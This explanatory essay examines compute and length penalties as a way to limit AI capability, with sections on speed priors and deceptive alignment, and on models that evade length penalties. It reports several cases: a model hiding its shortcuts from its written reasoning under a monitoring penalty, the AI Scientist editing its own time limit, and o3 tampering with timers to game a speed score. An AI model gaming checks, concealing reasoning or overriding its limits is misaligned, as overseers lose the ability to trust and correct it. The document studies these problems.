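The agent can lower its charge by predicting better or by staying where events are easy to predict. A delivery robot trained this way might choose a quiet corridor over a shorter route through a crowd. Both habits help when a sensor fails, because the agent can act on its predictions until the signal returns. Eysenbach and colleagues found that their agents were more robust and transferred better to new tasks. The agents also earned up to five times as much reward as ones trained with a standard information bottleneck, which charges for the bits in each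 observation even when the agent could have predicted them.

A designer who uses a moderate penalty on bits to try to weaken an agent might therefore get one that copes better with unfamiliar conditions. The agent might also miss a correction, like Halpern and Pass's agent that stopped reading early. The method doesn't penalize computation inside the encoder or the predictor.

### Charging for running time

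Some alignment researchers care less about how capable a system is under a compute penalty than about what kind of program the penalty selects. A speed prior is a bias in training towards programs that run quickly. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the term in 2002 for a theory of prediction that favours explanations a computer can generate fast. Researchers now hope that a speed prior would prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model with some other goal behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it. Such a model has to work out both what its developers want and how good behaviour serves its own goal. The second calculation takes extra steps, so the fastest program that performs well in training should leave it out.

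The main doubt is about programs that search for other programs. If a system has to handle many different tasks, the fastest approach may be to look for a suitable method each time. A quick search may settle on a method that is simple to describe, and the penalty on the search doesn't guarantee that the method is fast or non-deceptive. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, sketched a proof that if such a search can produce a deceptive program for some task, one can construct a task whose smallest solution is deceptive.

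The effect of a compute penalty also depends on which runs it covers. A limit on the longest run leaves spare time on every easier input, and a model could use that time to plan a deception. A penalty on the average run leaves less spare time. A model with memory could weaken either method by spreading a long calculation over many tasks. Fast programs may also rely on shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar inputs, much as models trained with short reasoning did worse on unfamiliar maths.

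Experiments with length penalties can't settle whether a compute penalty lowers capability, because a token count leaves out the computation inside the model. Graves's adaptive computation time is a closer match to such a penalty, since it penalizes computation steps.

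## Training experiments: how models avoid the penalty

Length penalties, including the simple limit in NVIDIA's study, made models write much less, often with no loss of accuracy. But training reinforces any change that reduces the penalty and keeps the score, and a model can reduce the penalty without thinking less. The known cases of this fall into three groups.

| Failure | What the model does | What would catch it |
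|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Reasons in a response that the grader counts as a direct answer | Measuring the response instead of trusting its label |
| Uncounted place | Reasons in text that the penalty leaves out | Counting every token the model writes |
| Unwritten computation | Works out the answer inside the network | Counting operations, which catches only some of it |

### The wrong label

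A hybrid reasoning model is a language model that can answer directly or write out reasoning first. Many of these models write their reasoning between two markers. To answer directly, the model writes the closing marker immediately, leaving the reasoning section empty.

Developers want the model to reason only when a question needs it, so some of them pay extra for correct direct answers. AutoThink, a training method that Songjun Tu and colleagues published in 2025, starts from these rewards:

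| Label | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking | 2 | −1 |

The grader labels each response by checking only its first token. If that token is the closing marker, the response counts as non-thinking, whatever comes after it.

Suppose a model is right with probability p if it reasons and q if it doesn't. Open reasoning earns p on average, and a direct answer earns 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1. On an easy question with p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the direct answer earns 1.7 and open reasoning earns 0.95, so the model learns to answer directly, as the developer intended. On a hard question with p = 0.6 and q = 0.05, open reasoning earns 0.6 and a direct answer loses 0.85. But the model can also write the closing marker first and then reason, which earns 3p − 1, or 0.8 on the hard question. Reasoning after the marker earns more than open reasoning whenever p is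 above 1/2.

Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* that AutoThink's first stage produced this behaviour. On the 2024 AIME, the model's "non-thinking" answers averaged 10,845 tokens, against 11,976 for its "thinking" answers. About 23% of its answers carried the non-thinking label, so a developer who trusted the labels would have believed that the model skipped its reasoning on those problems. In one response to a question about the length of a morning walk, the model closed the reasoning section immediately, then wrote "Wait" and "Alternatively" and closed the section again before giving the correct answer.

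Two earlier methods tried to prevent this. Thinkless first trained the model to imitate about two million examples of properly labelled responses, 50 times the number of problems in the later reinforcement learning. Preparing the examples took a lot of computation. The finished model's non-thinking answers were short, at about 400 tokens, but it gave them on no more than 5% of the problems in any benchmark. AdaptThink instead set one token limit for all non-thinking answers. On the 2024 AIME, these answers still averaged between 4,000 and 6,500 tokens, depending on the settings.

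A single limit works badly because questions differ in how much text an honest direct answer needs. Suppose an easy question takes 100 tokens to answer directly and 600 with reasoning, and a hard question takes 900 to answer directly. A limit of 1,000 tokens lets the model reason under a false label on the easy question. A limit of 500 stops that but also rejects the honest direct answer to the hard question.

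### A limit for each question

Gan and colleagues set the limit separately for each question. After a reasoning model closes its reasoning section, it writes up a solution without the exploration and wrong turns. A direct answer should be about as long as that write-up. During training, the model attempts each question several times, and the limit is twice the average length of the write-ups in the thinking responses. The doubling allows for ordinary variation. If no thinking responses are available, the limit is 1,000 tokens.

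A non-thinking response that exceeds the limit scores −2, even if its answer is right. Long reasoning falsely labeled as non-thinking therefore scores worse than a wrong answer with a true label. The original model solved one problem about a continued fraction with 1,342 tokens of reasoning and a 479-token write-up. If the write-ups for that question averaged 479 tokens, the limit would be 958, and the trained model's direct answer of 579 tokens would be within it.

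The researchers trained three models this way and tested them on five maths benchmarks:

| Starting model | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 12,736 → 5,893 | 37.0% → 41.0% |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 6,612 → 3,908 | 43.0% → 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 9,833 → 4,760 | 53.0% → 54.2% |

To measure how often the first model avoided the penalty, Gan and colleagues searched its non-thinking answers for words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check". On every dataset, fewer than 10% of these answers contained such words. A model could reason without using those words, but the non-thinking answers averaged only 837 tokens, which also suggests that avoidance was rare.

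The researchers also repeated the training without the limit. The share of non-thinking answers containing the telltale words rose from 3.9% after 100 training steps to 17.9% after 300. By step 500 it was 94.2%, compared with 5.1% when the limit was in place. A developer who checked only at the start of training would have missed nearly all of the avoidance.

The limit explains less of the overall reduction in tokens. On the 2024 AIME, the first model answered directly only 1.7% of the time, yet its average output fell by half, from 16,865 tokens to 8,537. Nearly all of that reduction came from shorter reasoning under the correct label, where the rewards did not penalize length. Training cut off every response at 16,000 tokens, which probably explains part of it.

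The limit would also loosen if the model's write-ups grew longer. Training doesn't directly encourage this, because a longer write-up raises the limit for other answers to the question without increasing the reward for the response that contains it. Still, a designer who expected strong pressure against the limit would do better to set it using outside solutions, such as ones written by people or another model.

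Mislabeled reasoning is the easiest failure to fix. If the designer penalizes every token in the response, reasoning incurs the same penalty before and after the closing marker, so the model can't reduce the penalty by misplacing the marker.

### Reasoning in uncounted places

A penalty can count tokens accurately but cover only some of them. For instance, a designer might penalize tokens in the reasoning section but not in the answer, assuming that answers contain no reasoning. Liu and Honavar (2026) tested that assumption in *Thinking Leakage*. They trained three hybrid models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, only in the mode that answers directly. They used reinforcement learning, imitation of worked examples, and a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output.

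This training pushed the models only towards better answers, with no penalty on tokens for them to avoid. On 120 problems from four recent maths competitions, the versions that improved most also used the most words typical of written reasoning, and their internal states had moved closest to those of a model reasoning openly.

To find out whether the return of reasoning caused the improvement, Liu and Honavar intervened inside the networks. As a language model writes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged one layer's numbers while the original model reasoned and again while it answered directly, then subtracted the direct-answering average from the reasoning average. The difference is a direction from direct answering towards reasoning.

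Steering means adding some of that difference to the layer's state at every token, without changing the model's parameters. When Liu and Honavar steered the original models in direct mode, the gain in accuracy was 92–110% of the gain in the best trained versions, even though the steered models had learned nothing new.

Counter-steering subtracts from a trained model the amount of the difference that training added. If part of the improvement depends on renewed reasoning, counter-steering should remove that part. Suppose training raises accuracy in direct mode from 20% to 40%, and counter-steering lowers it to 29%. Then 11 of the 20 points, or 55% of the gain, depended on the shift towards reasoning. In the nine trained versions that had both improved and moved towards reasoning, this share ranged from 42% to 79%.

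General damage to the models probably doesn't explain most of the accuracy lost under counter-steering. The models did repeat themselves more, but 91% of the accuracy loss remained when the researchers counted only responses that ended normally, and pushing the state in a random direction had almost no effect. Two other versions had become less accurate in training and had moved away from reasoning. Undoing that movement made them more accurate, which general damage wouldn't do.

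The remaining 21–58% of the gain isn't necessarily new skill, since a single direction may not capture every way reasoning returns. The study also covers only small models and competition maths. Within those limits, it shows that pressure for accuracy restores reasoning in a mode meant to work without it. Penalizing only the reasoning section would add a second pressure that moves reasoning out of that section.

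The size of the shift also depends on the training method. At the same accuracy, training two of the models to imitate examples moved them more than twice as far towards reasoning as reinforcement learning did. A developer therefore can't tell from a rise in accuracy how much reasoning has come back.

The length of wrong answers can also go unpenalized. Under the simple reward from *Think Dense, Not Long*, a wrong answer earns 0 however long it is, so a model that is unlikely to succeed loses nothing by writing more. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. When researchers rewarded the small model Qwen3-4B for short reasoning, its output at first got shorter without losing accuracy. Later in training, the average length rose again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer.

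The developers of the Kimi models use a penalty that covers this case. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give its formula. The model answers a question several times, and each response receives a length score

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

which runs from 0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response keeps its score, positive or negative. A wrong response keeps only a negative score, so the model loses points for a long failure but can't earn any by failing quickly.

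Counting every token would close all the gaps in this group that involve the model's own text. It wouldn't cover thinking done for the model by a tool or a helper. The designer would again have to decide which computation to attribute to the model.

### Unwritten computation

Even a complete count of tokens misses work that a model does without writing. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) argues for moving reasoning out of the text. It trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 for each token. On a test of school-level problems, the average response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By this formula, the average reward on the test still rose, from about 0.15 (0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4) to about 0.21 (0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4).

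A designer who wants a limited system might welcome that result, but the paper treats it as a fault. It proposes latent reasoning instead, in which the model does part of its reasoning in its internal state.

Developers are also building this kind of reasoning into large commercial models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that sends a model's internal state through the same layers several times. Each extra pass adds computation that doesn't appear as text.

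A designer could catch extra passes by counting operations, much as Graves's adaptive computation time penalizes a network for each internal step. But a model can learn to do the same task with fewer operations. Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small to multiply without written working. An ordinary network uses about the same number of operations for every token, so writing fewer tokens reduced the computation for each multiplication. An operation count would correctly record this saving, even though the model could still multiply, because most of the work had moved into training, which the count leaves out. The designer would have to penalize computation during training too, or test directly what the model can do.

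None of these cases shows that a length penalty alone makes a model move its reasoning out of the text. Deng and colleagues deliberately removed the written steps, and developers choose latent reasoning as a design. When Zavidnyi and colleagues limited a small model to short reasoning, it became less accurate on hard problems, which suggests that it couldn't do all of the missing work internally. Larger networks, or networks with recurrent layers, may be able to do more of it.

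### What happens to the written record

Developers and automated monitors read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, so a penalty that changes this reasoning can also make the model harder to supervise. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without properly doing the task) was also applied to a model's written reasoning. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

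Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes this as a small run that contributed to no production model. Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If those features track the number of shortcuts, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

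Google's penalty depended on the content of the reasoning, not its length. The model could have avoided the penalty completely by choosing different words, without writing fewer tokens. The accident therefore provides little evidence about how a thinking penalty affects effort. But it shows how quickly training can separate what a model writes from what it does once the text affects the reward.

Penalties on length seem to do less damage of this kind. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,223 competition maths problems. They compared the Kimi penalty, a fixed token limit, and L1, which sets a target length. They used three target lengths for L1, making 15 combinations of model and penalty in total.

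Their first measure was faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning explains the model's decisions. Other language models predicted the trained model's answer to a question from its answer to a similar one, first without its reasoning and then with it. The score is the share of the gap to perfect prediction that the reasoning closes, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% gives a score of 33%. This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. On Olmo3-7B, L1 cut the reasoning by about 70%, and the score fell from 38.4% to around 21%.

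Most of the loss came from less consistent answers, which no explanation can make up for. When the original Olmo3-7B was asked whether patients had diabetes, it answered yes for every patient whose blood glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After training with L1's middle length, it answered yes for about half of the patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal levels. It still named raised glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer reliably followed that rule. Shortening the reasoning alone didn't have this effect. The Kimi penalty cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, and its faithfulness score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

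The second measure was monitorability, or whether a reader of the reasoning can tell that something improper has influenced the answer. The researchers gave the models hints about what a user wanted to hear, or added a line to a medical question saying that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Another language model then read only the reasoning and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. The trained models' reasoning showed such influences about as often as the original models' did, even when it was much shorter. Mentioning an influence can take a single sentence, so a model can shorten its reasoning a great deal and still include it. Unlike Google's penalty, the training also gave the models no incentive to leave that sentence out.

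A shorter record can also look more accurate than it is. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether posts broke the company's rules. They rewarded correct decisions and didn't penalize length, yet the written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but mainly because the model made fewer statements that could be wrong. The remaining text was often a justification composed to fit the decision. If reasoning shrinks under a thinking penalty, a designer therefore can't assume that the penalty caused it or that the remaining text describes how the model decided.

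The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Severe length penalties could add to the problem. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that monitorability declined under very heavy compression, and that the decline depended on how much the reasoning had shrunk relative to its original length, not on its final length. Using a penalty to lower capability may require compression that heavy, but saving money does not.

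## Observed systems: programs, organisms and products that pay for computation

Many systems already operate under charges or limits on computation. Programs run under time limits, animals have to feed their brains, and customers buy language models' answers by the token. Nobody designed these systems to stay weak, so they can't show how well a deliberate attempt would work. They do show what happens to a charge or limit over longer periods and under stronger pressure for results than in the training experiments.

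### Programs that tampered with the limit

In 2024 the company Sakana AI and researchers at two universities released a system that automates machine-learning research. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes how it uses language models to generate an idea, test it in code, write a paper about the results and review the paper. Its developers gave each experiment two hours to run. When one experiment hit that limit, the system edited its own code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run it made its program relaunch itself repeatedly until the program crashed.

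*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the developers as saying that the system did such things "occasionally". The system wrote hundreds of papers in a week, but the developers don't say how many attempts it made, so the episode shows that this can happen but not how often. The developers found the attempts easy to spot and patch.

The two-hour limit was meant as a cap, but it was in code that the system could edit. The limit also wasn't part of the system's own goal, so the episode doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem about agents that keep their goals.

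In a case from the following year, a model tampered with a measurement, which is closer to what that theorem leaves open. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a program that ran as fast as possible. Its program copied an answer that the scoring system had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. The clock was timing the program rather than o3's own thinking, but a thinking penalty relies on a meter in the same way.

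METR's figures cover all kinds of cheating, not only cheating with clocks. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a second set, RE-Bench, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring program. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a forum post about a later replication attempt, identifies the worst-affected task as one scored on speed, in which the model has to make a training program run faster without changing its result.

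o3 seems to have understood what the user wanted, since it answered no all ten times METR asked whether one of its plans matched the user's intention. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, and knows of only one who cheated as the models did, though on rare occasions people started their clocks late.

Tasks scored on speed may be especially prone to cheating, because a program that stops the timer beats any honest one. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* examined solutions to a benchmark that asks models to speed up existing software. Based on repeated verdicts from another model, GPT-5, it classed about 30% of the solutions as cheats.

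Testers can also meter a model's computation from outside. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. The most successful model, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, resolved two. Its other 66 attempts cost at least $19,800 in total because it ran each one to the limit, as an agent does when it isn't charged for computation below a cap.

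Even this limit failed once. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the testers charged its usage at the rates of an older, cheaper model. This let Astra spend more than $300 at its real prices, and it disproved a third conjecture for $405. The testers didn't count that result. With the correct prices, the cap would have stopped Astra after two conjectures, though it was capable of disproving three.

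### A speed limit in digital evolution

A system can defeat a limit without understanding it. Joel Lehman and colleagues give an example in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, coped with harmful mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster, but Ofria wanted to hold replication rates constant. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

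Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They therefore seemed not to replicate in the test, although they replicated faster than their ancestors everywhere else.

Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and since the system tested organisms only when they mutated, its exact copies were not tested again. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism as soon as it replicated faster than its ancestors.

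Ofria's rule limited performance rather than penalizing thinking, so it resembles a thinking penalty only in how he enforced it. The rule failed while he relied on occasional tests and held once he measured continuously. A developer who only occasionally checks how hard a model is thinking is in the same position as Ofria before he made that change.

The same collection includes a case in which computation itself was limited. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. To prevent runaway computation, researchers limited how much processor time its programs could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. They stayed within the limit because they used no processor time, but they never finished.

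### Animal brains

Animals have spent energy on thinking for hundreds of millions of years. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* compares this to a thinking penalty: greater intelligence would probably always help an animal if it took no extra resources, but in practice its benefits have to outweigh the resources it uses. Natural selection enforces this trade-off without any animal calculating it, because animals whose brains use too much energy for the benefit they provide leave fewer offspring. This makes natural selection more like training than like an agent's own choice.

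Selection experiments can measure both the benefits and the drawbacks of a larger brain. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. By the fifth generation, the two groups differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports the effect named in its title. The large-brained fish had less gut tissue, and the females among them grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

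Brain size is still only a rough guide to ability. It didn't predict how the guppies learned when the rewarded choice kept switching. The biologists Healy and Rowe also disputed the claim that larger brains had improved the fish's learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended the claim in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013).

Fruit flies give better evidence that a penalty can lower capability itself. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) tested flies from populations bred for long life. When young, these flies were almost 40% worse at learning about smells, though the difference disappeared with age. Conversely, flies bred to learn well had shorter lives. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that populations that had adapted to a poor diet had also become worse at learning.

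Biologists distinguish the cost of having an ability from the cost of using it. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) looked for a cost of use by comparing flies that repeatedly had to learn with flies of the same genotype that didn't. Their earlier experiments had pointed to a cost of having the ability, because flies bred for better learning competed less well as larvae whether or not they ever used that ability.

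A thinking penalty normally applies only when an agent thinks. A fly's learning ability burdens it all its life, as a penalty on stored skills would burden an agent, so selection can remove the ability if its benefits don't outweigh that burden.

Gaining an ability doesn't always require large trade-offs, either. *Nasonia* wasps bred for faster associative learning improved within ten generations without growing larger brains, so a charge on brain size would not have risen with their ability. *What are the costs of learning?* checked traits including lifespan, fat reserves and egg production, and found only modest trade-offs.

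Even a heavy charge for thinking doesn't keep capability low when thinking brings large benefits. Brains in the human line roughly tripled in size over about three million years, although every increase required more food. The same kind of demand keeps a fly's learning modest on a poor diet, but it didn't stop human brains from growing, because the benefits were larger.

### Models that customers pay for by the token

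Commercial language models charge a price per token, and many also have a setting for how much effort the model makes. The customer pays, so the price limits how much thinking people buy but is not part of the model's own objective. It is evidence of how a charge affects demand, and at present it deters very little use.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right for a total of $116.28, or $2.33 per problem. If an expert's day is worth $400, GPT-6 Astra's price would have to rise about 170-fold before the expert became cheaper.

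All five agents ran at their highest effort setting, with access to the web:

| Agent | Solved, out of 50 | Tokens written | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.9 million | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 7.2 million | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 5.8 million | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 23.0 million | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 9.7 million | $312 at list prices |

Each agent ran only once, so a difference of one or two problems means little, but larger gaps are informative. DeepSeek wrote 25 times as many tokens as Astra and solved 22 fewer problems. A designer who measured thinking by token count would conclude that the most capable agent thought the least, and under a charge per token that agent would pay the least.

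The table also includes one problem on which Opus returned nothing because it repeatedly reached its maximum output length. It solved the same problem in a separate test without web access.

Lowering the effort setting reduces spending by very different amounts in different models. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on whole physics research projects, moving from the highest setting to the one below it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost by 73%, from $10.35 to $2.79, and GPT-6 Astra's by 29%, from $26.91 to $19.21. Costs also vary widely within a setting. At the highest one, Astra's median cost was $15.24, but one attempt in twenty cost more than $90. A customer can turn the setting back up at any time, so lowering it reduces effort without reducing the model's capability.

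A tester measuring capability has to account for spending. METR (2026) describes two ways to do this. The tester can raise spending until the score stops improving much, which works only if the score levels off. The tester can also fix a score and find out how much spending it takes to reach it.

### How fast a fixed price loses its force

The spending needed to reach a fixed score is falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, according to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found yearly declines by factors of 9 to 900, depending on the milestone, but the organization no longer considers those figures ideal evidence, partly because they don't account for reasoning models.

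These rates give an idea of how long a fixed price would deter an agent. Suppose a designer sets the price so high that the thinking a task needs costs m times what the task is worth. The agent leaves the task alone. If the cost of that performance then falls by a factor of k each year while the price per unit stays the same, the task becomes worth doing after

12 × ln(m) / ln(k) months.

| Cost of the thinking ÷ value of the task, at the start | Cost falls 5 times a year | Cost falls 10 times a year |
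|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 24 months |
| 1,000 | 52 months | 36 months |

A price that makes thinking cost ten times what it is worth to the agent would therefore deter the agent for a year to a year and a half. To keep the deterrent equally strong, the designer would have to raise the price by 14–21% every month, on top of any increase needed to match rising stakes.

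A lower price that only shortens the agent's thinking restrains it less as soon as the price starts to fall. The ticket-buying agent examined 5 plans on average when it was charged 0.02 points per plan. If that charge fell at Epoch AI's rates, the agent would examine 11 to 16 plans after one year and 56 to 158 after three.

The speed of the decline depends on whether it is measured in tokens or dollars. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get roughly 27% right. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost in dollars fell only about threefold, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. At those rates, the total charge for the same score would have halved about every two and a half months under a fixed charge per token, and about every five months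 under a charge proportional to dollars. The exact rates mean little because they come from a single pair of models, but the gap shows how far token counts can diverge from dollar costs when models change.

A fixed spending cap loosens in the same way. At Epoch AI's rates, the $300 allowed in *FrontierMath Erdős* would buy as much after a year as $1,500 to $3,000 did at the start.

Epoch AI warns that the fall in costs may slow. Models may need some minimum size to do general work, and benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models that learned by imitating larger ones. If costs only halved each year, a price ten times too high would stay too high for about 40 months.

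Most of this fall comes from new models, better software and newer hardware, so a price on one unchanging model running on one machine wouldn't erode like this. It would start to erode when the developer replaced the model or its hardware, or when the agent could hand its work to a newer model.
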